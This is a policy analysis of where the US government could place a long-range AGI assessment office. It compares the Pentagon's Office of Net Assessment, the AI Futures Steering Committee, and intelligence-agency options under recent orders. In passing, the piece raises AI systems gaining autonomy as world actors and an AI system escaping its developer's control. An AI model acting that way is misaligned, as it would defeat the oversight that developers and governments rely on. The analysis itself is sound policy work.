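# Where the US Government Could Place a Long-Range AGI Assessment Office

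## What a long-range AGI assessment office would do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A long-range AGI assessment office would continually study where AGI is heading over the coming years, how it would affect US security, and which choices are still open. The US government has no established office for this work. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (ONA) came closest in method. It compared the United States with its rivals for five decades, until the Secretary of Defense ordered it disestablished in March 2025. Five places could plausibly house the work: a revived ONA, the intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department's AI center, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and a new body.

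### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI vary. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, traces one to a 1997 paper on international security. That definition covered systems that could take over almost any industrial or military task that needs a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and on that scale ChatGPT already counted as Emerging AGI. Some people use economic thresholds instead, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%. METR's own working definition is AI that could take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on projects that last months. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has a stricter definition.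 In November 2024 it described AGI as equal to or better than people in all cognitive domains, the news site MeriTalk reported.

Systems already on sale meet DeepMind's lowest level of AGI, while an office that adopted the commission's wording might wait years for AGI as less capable systems upset military balances. For security work, the most usable definition is probably one that names the dangerous abilities. Harrigan (2026), a North Carolina representative, proposed one to Congress in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It covers systems that match or exceed human experts across many domains, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, persuasion, research, acting autonomously and improving themselves. A model that outperformed every accountant and lawyer but could not plan a cyberattack might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but not this one. The weakness of any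 such list is that it reflects only the dangers people worried about when it was written.

### Assessment and the jobs next to it

Net assessment is the Pentagon's method for comparing the long-term strengths, weaknesses and trends of the United States and its rivals. The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2020) officially defines it as comparative analysis of the military, technological, political, economic and other factors that govern the relative military capability of nations. Its purpose is to find problems and opportunities that deserve senior defense officials' attention. For example, a count of Chinese data centers becomes part of a net assessment only when someone compares it with the American count and asks which side the trend favors.

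*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, gives a rough idea of what a net assessment of AGI might look like. It compares the United States and China on current technology, national ambition and infrastructure, with mixed results. Private AI investment in the United States was almost nine times China's in 2023, while China generated about twice as much electricity in 2022 (8,950 terawatt-hours against 4,439). But the memo is advocacy. Within a few pages it moves from comparing the two countries to recommending "moonshot" programs, and a net assessment is supposed to come before the strategy.

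Long-range assessment is continuing analysis of where a technology or rivalry is heading over years and what choices that leaves. Net assessment is one way to do it. Net assessment alone is not enough for AGI, because the Pentagon defines it as a comparison of nations, and some of the danger could come from a company, a terrorist or the AI itself.

Proposals for AI offices often mix this work with three other jobs. One is model evaluation, which means testing a particular model for particular abilities or dangers, usually close to its release. A typical evaluation would test whether a new model can break into a power company's network without human help. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, received such a task in June 2026. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA is to test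 new models against a secret benchmark to decide which count as frontier models, the most advanced class.

A long-range assessment office would use the findings of the evaluators and the intelligence agencies to study longer-term questions, such as how long an American company's lead would last if it reached AGI a year before any Chinese company, and what Beijing might be tempted to do in the meantime. Intelligence agencies would still find out what others are hiding, including whether Beijing has decided to fund a crash program for AGI and how large it is. Policymakers would still choose a course and answer for it, for example when deciding whether the United States should tighten its limits on chip sales to China.

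Real proposals seldom separate assessment from other work. Harrigan's amendment would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon. Its assessment work would be defining tiers of AGI and running wargames, but it would also write response plans and develop countermeasures against enemy AI. The amendment therefore supports an assessment office only as part of a broader package.

### The questions it would have to answer

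In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a policy research organization, gave a Senate subcommittee a list of what AGI could do to national security. The five problems in Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, turn easily into questions:

- Would the first country to reach AGI gain a decisive weapon, for example a cyberattack that disabled an enemy's defenses at a stroke?
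- As militaries adopted AGI widely, would the balance of power shift, say from forces that hide to forces that find them?
- Would AGI coach non-experts through building dangerous weapons?
- Could an AI system gain enough autonomy to count as an actor on the world stage in its own right?
- Would the race to build AGI make war more likely?

RAND also ran a crisis game that shows what people would need to know before they could answer. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support after its model crossed a performance threshold that the company claimed was AGI. The players had to judge two technical questions: whether 12 months was realistic, and whether the company's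 model was AGI.

The players also wanted a quick answer on whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage favored aggressive responses that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead over China in exchange for an understanding with it. Players' estimates of how much time was left depended on how they defined AGI. Six runs of one invented scenario cannot show what a real president's advisers would do, but they do show which facts the players wanted but did not have.

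Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, would not have supplied those facts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research, held in the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants argued that benchmarks are poorly suited to judging strategic risk. An official learns little from a model's good score on the law school admission test about whether it can automate research, work alone for long periods or shape a military decision. One speaker preferred to think of AGI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, and another as a system able to "automate the process of automation". The meeting's policy options include signposts, which are observable signs that AI is nearing such a threshold. Long-range assessment involves choosing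 the signposts and watching them over years, as distinct from evaluation, which checks one model against them.

Discussion at the same meeting made Mitre's question about the balance of power harder to answer. China's "AI Plus" strategy emphasizes spreading AI through existing industries more than being first to a breakthrough. If spreading AI turns out to matter more, an office that tracked only the most advanced models would miss the more important competition. Participants also identified two ways AI could lead to war. States might escalate to seize or block a lead in AI, or fast automated systems might cause a miscalculation that leads to escalation.

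The need for this work looks well supported, but the need for a separate office to do it is more of an inference. Mitre asked government to understand the technology, look for uses and prepare for contingencies, but did not propose an institution. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a hub, partly modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, that would mostly coordinate and plan across agencies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for the event.

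### How far ahead is "long range"?

Some leading developers expect AGI soon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested it could come within this decade. Skeptics cited at the Capitol meeting put it ten to twenty years away. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario, *AI 2027*, with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the scenario's progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it.

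On such timelines, "long range" makes sense as a description of the decisions at stake but not of the wait for AGI. A power station, an alliance or a defense strategy will outlast several generations of AI models, and officials have to commit to them before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. An office could therefore consider several possible arrival dates, such as 2028 or 2038, and spend most of its effort on what would follow in each case.

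Even so, its work would soon be out of date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own from an expert panel he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
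| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026; the solution had yet to be formally validated in October |

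Todd's forecast for AI performance on FrontierMath was higher than most, yet AI passed his end-of-2026 figure a year early. A yearly report with that forecast would have been wrong before the next edition came out. Harrigan proposed yearly as the minimum frequency for the Pentagon's classified assessments of rivals' military AI.

Forecasts erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, and the Special Competitive Studies Project expected the "next level of AGI" during 2025. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Test scores seem to become outdated faster than other measures, and the Capitol participants trusted them least.

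Todd attributes his early errors mainly to uncertainty about whether a recent speed-up would last, which nobody could tell in early 2025. He often chose a forecast between the two possibilities. The leaders of AI companies came closest. Developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months. They may have done well because they can see unreleased models. But they also have reasons to sound confident, and confident forecasts would have done well in a year of fast progress even without inside information. Their record is therefore only weak evidence that inside information improves forecasts.

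### Four tests for a home

The company in RAND's game is a useful case for comparing the candidates. Suppose it telephones Washington tomorrow to announce that it has AGI.

Developer data is information that only AI developers have about their unreleased models, training plans, computing use, internal test results and how much of their research AI does. An office does well on this test if its staff have followed developers' internal results for years and can tell a sudden jump from a steady trend. It does badly if they learn of results when the public does, or have seen only finished models in the weeks before release.

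The office then has to judge the claim. To do this well, it needs technical staff who could have run the company's tests themselves and can explain why the threshold does or does not matter. Without them, it would have to ask the company's own engineers what the results mean. Harrigan suggested that the Pentagon should, at a minimum, have graduate-level education or equivalent experience in the field among at least half of its technical staff, and postings of 90 days or more at AI companies.

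The office's staff would need security clearances to compare the company's claim with secret reporting on China's program. The office should still publish a version of its analysis for outsiders to check. If it classified everything, it could not show its reasoning to the outside researchers most likely to find a mistake in it, and it would struggle to hire them.

Policy reach is how directly an office's findings get to people who can act on them, and in how many departments. The company's announcement would concern defense, export controls, energy supply and diplomacy. An office with good reach could get its judgment to the officials responsible for all of these within days, while one with poor reach would persuade only one secretary, or send up a paper that stalls in the chain of command.

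### Who reports to whom

| Candidate | Line upward |
|---|---|
| ONA, if revived on its old terms | Director to the Secretary of Defense |
| Intelligence agencies | The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees them and reports to the President; the NSA also answers to the Secretary of Defense |
| The Commerce Department's AI center, first the AI Safety Institute, then CAISI and now CAISSI | To the Secretary of Commerce |
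| National laboratories | In most cases a contractor runs the laboratory for the Energy Department, under the Secretary of Energy |
| A new body | Wherever its founders place it; the Special Competitive Studies Project wanted a small team of technology strategists under the Vice President |

The administration already has an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Task Force, led by the DNI, Jay Clayton. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, under an executive order of September 29, 2026. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new term covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-set goals (Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). AI developers usually use the word for something far narrower, a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence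 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found departments using both "SI" and "AI", sometimes on the same page. Under the order, the President's science adviser must also propose a new legal definition of Super Intelligence. Until Congress adopts one, an office with a mandate to study "Super Intelligence" would have to cover spam filters as well as AGI.

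## The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon has compared the United States with its rivals over the long term since 1973, and in December 2025 Congress told it to study AGI as well. The experience and the legal duty belong to different bodies. The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) had analysts, a method and a research budget, but the Secretary of Defense could close it with a memo. The Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Congress created in the defense act for fiscal 2026, must look ahead to AGI but has no staff or money of its own. The best case for the Pentagon probably depends on combining the two, with analysts like ONA's working on the committee's questions.

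### The defense of ONA

Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked at ONA, described its merits in an essay on the website of the defense think tank CNAS (2025), about three weeks after Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed. In one of his examples, the common view after the Cold War was that China would become a responsible partner once it had joined the global community. ONA's analysts paid closer attention to China's leaders and concluded that they wanted the means to overturn the American-led order. Krepinevich calls those findings "prescient" because they anticipated today's military rivalry by several decades.

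Krepinevich puts ONA's staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, put the office's cost at $10 million to $20 million a year. The Pentagon's budget was about $850 billion, so even at $20 million, ONA received only about one dollar in every 42,500.

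The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) was small and ran no weapons programs, so its analysts had none to defend. An office that buys fighter jets has a reason to conclude that they will still matter in 2045. ONA's staff also had no daily crises to manage, so they could spend their time on questions 20 or 30 years away.

The director of the Office of Net Assessment was also the principal adviser to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense on net assessment, according to the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026). ("Secretary of War" has been an authorized second title for the Secretary of Defense since September 2025.) Only two people held the director's post permanently in 51 years: Andrew Marshall, from 1973 to 2015, and James Baker, from 2015 until the office closed. Secretaries of Defense served much shorter terms, and an AGI office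 would need the same continuity that the long-serving directors provided.

ONA also had some track record on AI. According to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026), a 2016 summary study identified a "Cambrian explosion", or sudden burst of new forms, in robotics and AI. The study predicted that war would become cheaper and faster, and that expensive equipment such as $90 million jets would lose some of its advantage. Ukraine has since used drones to destroy costly Russian ships and air defenses.

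Thomas Mahnken, a former top Pentagon strategist, questioned the closure in another passage of the Times report, reproduced in Joe.My.God.'s *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars*. He said ONA's purpose was to prepare the US military for long-term competition with major powers. Competition with China over AI is an example of this.

These are good examples, but ONA's admirers chose them. A fair record would also include the forecasts that failed, but the office's secrecy makes them hard to count. The subject of the 2016 study is also far from AGI. An analyst can see that cheap drones threaten expensive ships without having any idea when AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job.

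### How an ONA assessment works

The director chose a competition to examine, and outside researchers often did part of the groundwork under contract. ONA's staff then studied how separate trends would affect one another. Defense One describes a data-driven "system-of-systems" approach that linked trends in technology, military affairs and labor. For example, a shortage of young recruits makes robots more valuable to an army, and that changes which side gains when robots get cheaper.

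The finished assessment went to a few senior people. Baker's assessments informed decisions by the Secretary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other cabinet officers, according to a biography on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Jim Baker* page, though biographies of this kind usually flatter their subjects. The public sometimes got a version too, as when the 2016 study became the basis for an unclassified examination by Harvard's Belfer Center in 2017.

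Analysts applying the method to AGI might first ask whether the United States or China would gain more if AI could do the work of a military planning staff. One contractor could study how far Chinese commanders would trust a machine's plan. Another could estimate how much computing power each side could keep running during a war. If the studies showed that American models were better but American data centers were easier to destroy, the Secretary would learn of the weakness years before it mattered.

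### Why Hegseth closed it

In a memo dated March 13, 2025, Hegseth ordered officials to reassign all of ONA's employees and cancel its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would rebuild the office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities", according to Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025).

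Lubin (2025) reports in *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* that Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, put the saving from the closure at $20 million. Senator Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, objected to the decision. The saving was tiny by the Pentagon's standards, and critics had a better complaint about ONA's usefulness. The Times called ONA "often secretive and sometimes opaque" and reported that only one or two people ever read some of its studies. That might be enough for a study of submarines if one of the readers was the Secretary, but it would not be enough for AGI, because the people who need the findings include officials in charge of export controls and power stations.

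The Pentagon's explanation for closing ONA is more worrying for anyone who wants to put an AGI office there. Defense One reported that a spokesperson described the closure as part of a series of cuts to research without immediate application to weapons. ONA existed to study questions without an immediate application, so it could never have met that standard, and a long-range AGI office would not meet it either.

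Politics probably played a part, and if so, good analysis would not have saved the office. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concludes that politics was at least part of the motive. It points to a post on X from a Pentagon account the day after the memo. The post accused ONA of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", a phrase that President Trump's supporters use for the investigation of his 2016 campaign.

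ONA was easy to close because Hegseth could do it by administrative action. Some other Pentagon offices have more protection. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, reports directly to the Secretary by law, and Breaking Defense noted that Hegseth could not change that arrangement himself. Congress could give a revived ONA the same protection. A bill posted on the website Bill Sponsor, apparently the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, would write the department's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board into law. Legal protection does not guarantee money, however. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also cut its independent weapons-testing office.

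### Whether ONA still exists

Sources conflict on whether ONA still exists. Defense One reported in May 2026 that the department had reinstated a smaller version of it in October 2025. But the Pentagon's own historical office lists the director of net assessment among "Former and Disestablished Positions" in a directory last updated on August 5, 2026. According to the entry, Hegseth disestablished both the office and the director's position. The entry ends with Baker's departure and doesn't mention a restoration.

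Some analysts may have returned, with a reduced budget, but without a director of the old rank. Neither source confirms this, but it is a likelier explanation than the directory being out of date. The directory's introduction warns that it is not comprehensive, but its editors recorded another change from October 2025, when a memo demoted the department's privacy and civil liberties official, and they usually note when the department brings a position back.

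Much of the case for ONA depends on the director's access to the Secretary. A few analysts several levels down could still write good papers on AGI, but they would need someone else's permission to send them to the Secretary. A proposal to "use ONA" should therefore say whether it means the surviving staff or the office as it was before March 2025.

### The committee with AGI in its mandate

Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense act is the closest thing in US law to an order for a long-range AGI assessment. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and submit a public report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. Its mandate ends on December 31,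 2027.

Some of the committee's duties are long-range assessment. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, it has to forecast how AI will develop, assess where adversaries are heading and analyze the threats. Its other work is policymaking. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) highlights the committee's duty to write a "proactive policy" for how the Pentagon evaluates, adopts and governs advanced AI and limits its risks. That policy has to cover systems that approach AGI. The same officials would therefore judge where AI is going and decide how the Pentagon responds, a combination of roles that ONA's design avoided.

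Section 1533 of the same act assigns model evaluation to a separate team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. The team must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028, which is about when the steering committee expires, so the committee may finish its forecasts without seeing the team's full results.

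The committee's seats go to senior defense officials, whom DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls "top brass". Senator Mike Rounds's *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a similar bill from July 2025, named the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs, according to the summary on Congress Docket. It also gave seats to the vice chiefs of the military services, the chief digital and AI officer, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, among others.

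That list of under secretaries omits the under secretary for policy, whose office works on defense strategy. ONA could not have had a seat because Hegseth had closed it four months earlier. A committee of defense officials also has no regular place for the Commerce or Energy departments, the CIA or the AI developers. It can invite them, but guests have less reason than members to do the work between meetings.

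| | ONA before March 2025 | AI Futures Steering Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Pentagon directive | Act of Congress |
| People | About a dozen full-time staff | Senior officials with other jobs |
| Money | $10–20 million a year | None of its own |
| Subject | Long-term military competition | Advanced AI, including AGI |
| Main readers | The Secretary and a few other leaders | Congress and the public |
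| Lifespan | 51 years | Less than two years |

The Pentagon can afford analysts for the committee. Axios (2026) reported that its fiscal 2026 budget plan included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems. One five-hundredth of that would pay for an office larger than ONA. Without such an office, the vice chiefs would probably ask their own staffs for papers, and each staff would have a reason to protect its own service's programs.

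### The questions from Senator Banks

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has said the most about what the committee should study. He suggested six areas of study in a letter to Hegseth on March 3, 2026, reproduced in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

Banks asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress would speed up sharply, and whether this would give one country a lasting lead. That question would have suited ONA well. Banks also asked how far apart the Pentagon currently estimates American and Chinese models to be, what information it would need for a better estimate, and how Chinese scientists and officials think about AGI.

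The remaining areas, which are closer to intelligence and security work, cover how well Chinese developers protect their systems and how China might sabotage American AI development. Banks also asked whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese project from signs such as power use, cooling and chip shipments. In the letter, he acknowledged that the Pentagon could not answer all these questions alone, and proposed that the committee shape what the intelligence agencies collect by telling them which questions matter most.

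This is a good argument for the Pentagon. An office that only receives intelligence is limited to what the agencies chose to gather, while the committee's members include some of the agencies' most important customers. But almost every question in the letter is about China. A committee that followed it closely could miss dangers that begin in an American company, including an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

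Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, or by early May. It is unclear whether the briefing took place or whether the committee has met. Under the law's schedule, the committee should have held at least two meetings by December 2026. The report due in January will be the first good evidence of whether the Pentagon took the task seriously. The committee will then have 11 months left unless Congress extends its mandate.

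### How the Pentagon does on the four tests

The Pentagon has poor access to AI developers' data, at least for this kind of work. The Emerging Technology Observatory classes Section 1535 as a law that applies mainly to government, and nothing in its summary requires companies to give the committee information. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, can examine some new models through its testing, but not the companies' training plans.

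Being a large customer can also make it harder for the Pentagon to get information from AI developers. Defense One reported that in March 2026 the White House designated the developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company's executives refused to let the government use its tools for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. An assessment office inside the Pentagon might have to ask a company for its most sensitive results during such a dispute. Other developers might worry that what they told the analysts would reach the department's contract negotiators.

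A shortage of technical staff is another weakness. In 2022 the Pentagon put one office in charge of overseeing its responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled only three of its 10 positions by February 2026. An office like ONA might attract people more easily, because it offers time to think and a chance to influence the Secretary, and it can hire outside researchers by contract. But contractors are poorly suited to situations where a company announces AGI and the Secretary wants a judgment within days. ONA's last director has joined Anthropic to study how AI is affecting American institutions and competition with China.

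The Pentagon does better on classification. Its analysts can work with secret reporting on Chinese forces, and the 2016 robotics study shows that ONA could turn restricted work into something outsiders could read. The committee's public report would go further. New recruits might have to wait, though. Peck (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds* that security clearance backlogs and slow hiring have held up Pentagon research. A machine-learning researcher with other job offers may not wait for a clearance.

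A Pentagon office could influence policy very effectively inside the department, but its influence elsewhere is uncertain. If the committee follows the Rounds bill, its co-chairs could take a finding straight to the Secretary, and its members could change budgets and war plans. The Pentagon also has a voice in the White House's Super Intelligence Force through Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is one of the four officials President Trump chose to lead it (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), but it has no statutory authority. For now, whether a Pentagon study reached the rest of the government would depend heavily on Michael's interest in it.

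Banks's later letters suggest that such a study would need to cover more than the Pentagon. In May 2026 he wrote about the security risks of advanced AI to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and State, the national cyber director and the President's science adviser, all outside the Pentagon (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). In August he sent the Treasury Secretary questions about unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). One senator's letters are thin evidence, but Baker, the former ONA director, has made a similar point. He told Defense One that AI's effects on national security extend far beyond the military, and that the greatest risk is to "the long-term viability of present institutions in war and in peace."

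## The case for the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies have two advantages over the Pentagon as a home for long-range AGI assessment. They can learn what foreign governments hide about their AI programs, and their reports already reach the President and most of the departments that would have to respond. Their main disadvantage is that they study foreign countries, while American companies build the most advanced AI. They would also have to rebuild a long-range staff, because the Director of National Intelligence closed theirs in 2025.

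### What only the agencies can find out

If Beijing ordered a secret model, probably only an intelligence agency would find out in time, whereas anyone can download and test a model that a Chinese company has published. The agencies intercept messages, photograph sites from orbit and recruit people inside foreign programs. The players in RAND's crisis game learned of China's AGI program from intelligence reports, and a real president probably would too. The agencies have also spent decades looking for hidden nuclear plants, so spotting a secret Chinese project, which Senator Banks asked about, is familiar work for them.

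If a forecast depended on whether a Chinese company had enough chips for a very large training run, an agency's analyst could ask for intelligence on the company's suppliers, while a think tank researcher would have to wait for a leak.

### How the agencies write an estimate

The agencies also have a practiced method for making judgments from poor evidence. Its best-known product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by all the agencies that know about a subject. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, manages the process.

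A senior official, a military commander or a congressional committee usually asks for the estimate. The council's specialist on the subject writes the questions it should answer, and the agencies comment on them. Analysts then write a draft, and agency representatives argue over it line by line. Outside experts sometimes read it too. Finally, the DNI chairs a meeting of the agency heads to approve the text. An agency that still disagrees can put its dissent in the estimate.

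Analysts give each important judgment a likelihood and often a level of confidence. Each likelihood term has a fixed range, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 20% to 45% for "unlikely". Confidence is high, moderate or low, depending on how good the evidence is. An estimate might judge it unlikely that China will build AGI by 2030, but with low confidence, because the reporting came from two junior engineers. If a senior official in Beijing later confirmed their account, the confidence would rise while the likelihood stayed the same. A president who knew the confidence was low might pay for more spying before changing the defense budget.

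The method can produce wrong answers. In 2002 the agencies wrote an estimate on Iraq in about three weeks, and judged with high confidence that the country had chemical and biological weapons. It had no stockpiles of either. The State Department's intelligence bureau correctly dissented from the estimate's view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. An AGI estimate would need dissents like that one, because experts disagree widely about timing.

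Speed is also a problem. A full estimate often takes months, and AI exceeded Todd's forecast for the FrontierMath test within months of when he made it. The agencies can write shorter papers in days, but these get less of the cross-checking that makes an estimate valuable.

### The end of Global Trends

Until 2025 the National Intelligence Council had its own long-range forecasters, the Strategic Futures Group. Their main product was *Global Trends*, a public report on where the world was heading. According to *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a QOSHE column critical of the cuts, the report first appeared in 1997, with a new edition every four or five years that looked 15 to 20 years ahead. The column credits past editions with foreseeing the possibility of global pandemics. *Global Trends* was the agencies' closest equivalent to long-range AGI assessment, but it covered the whole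 world and appeared too rarely to keep up with AI.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced a reorganization of her office on August 20, 2025. ODNI expected to shrink by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year (ODNI 2025). An ODNI fact sheet lists the Strategic Futures Group among the offices she was eliminating. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* report and concluded that it broke professional standards to promote a political agenda.

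Former officials gave the New York Times a different explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the draft. But one of ODNI's own complaints was that the agenda "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". That is worrying because one reason to forecast 20 years ahead is to find out whether today's priorities are wrong.

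The National Intelligence Council survived and can still produce estimates. It moved to ODNI's main campus and took over some of the work of centers that Gabbard cut back, including those for cyber threats and biosecurity. ODNI lists removing "politicized leadership" at the council among its achievements. Gabbard told IARPA, the agencies' advanced research arm, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts. Her successor, Jay Clayton, could probably re-create the forecasting group without asking Congress, but a later DNI could close it just as easily.

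### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the NSA a central role in testing AI on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under section 3, officials must build a classified benchmark of how well AI models perform at hacking and other cyber work. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

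The next step is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If the model would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The NSA might use that time to test whether the model can break into a hospital's network. The hospital's software suppliers could then use the model to fix the weaknesses before the public gets access. The order rules out any mandatory license for new models.

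Trump refused to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). White House AI adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

For long-range assessment, the difference between 30 and 90 days matters less than the record of results the tests could build up. If the NSA gave every leading model the same secret tests for several years, its analysts could see whether hacking ability was rising steadily or had suddenly jumped. Developers could not train their models to pass tests they had never seen. No public benchmark has that advantage, and it may be the best argument for doing the assessment near the NSA.

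### NSPM-11

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden-era memorandum NSM-25. It directs the DNI to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens US security or competitiveness. This covers everything from chips to finished applications, as well as foreign governments' AI policies, and would supply roughly the half of a net assessment that covers China. The Secretary of State must also plan how to share the findings with allies.

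The NSA set up the AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI. NSPM-11 separately directs the center, along with the DNI and the defense and energy secretaries, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partners may share warnings of threats, stage practice attacks, help vet employees and improve data center security. One danger is distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers.

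The center's staff could learn a good deal about American developers from this work. Someone who helps guard a company's data center would probably notice if it doubled in size. But the companies would be letting the NSA in for protection, and they might stop if its staff passed what they saw to forecasters without permission.

### What neither document covers

| | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11's task for the DNI | Long-range AGI assessment |
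|---|---|---|---|
| Whose AI | Any developer's, with early access only if the developer agrees | Foreign countries' | American and foreign, side by side |
| Which abilities | Cyber | Any that threaten the United States | Any that affect security, including AI research |
| When | Mostly the weeks before release | No set period | Years ahead |
| Result | A decision on whether a model is "covered" | Intelligence reports | A comparison, with the choices still open |

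Suppose an American company has a model that does most of its AI research, and the company plans to keep the model internal for a year. It would not have to tell the NSA. If it did, the benchmark would measure how well the model hacks, which is useful but does not show how fast the company's AI will now improve. Meanwhile, the DNI's analysts might find that the best Chinese company is 18 months behind. Neither document assigns anyone to combine these two facts and work out what Beijing might do about a widening gap.

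The President could fill this gap with one more paragraph of instructions. The omissions therefore show only that nobody has yet assigned the work to the agencies, not that the agencies are unsuited to it.

### Limits on studying American companies

The law is a more lasting obstacle. Executive Order 12333, which has governed US intelligence work since 1981, treats most companies incorporated in the United States as "US persons", with many of the protections citizens have. The agencies can use public information about these companies, or information a company agrees to share, but they may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about a US person's domestic activities. For example, the NSA could not lawfully tap a US developer's email just to learn its training plans. NSPM-11 also forbids the national security agencies to develop or use AI for unlawful surveillance.

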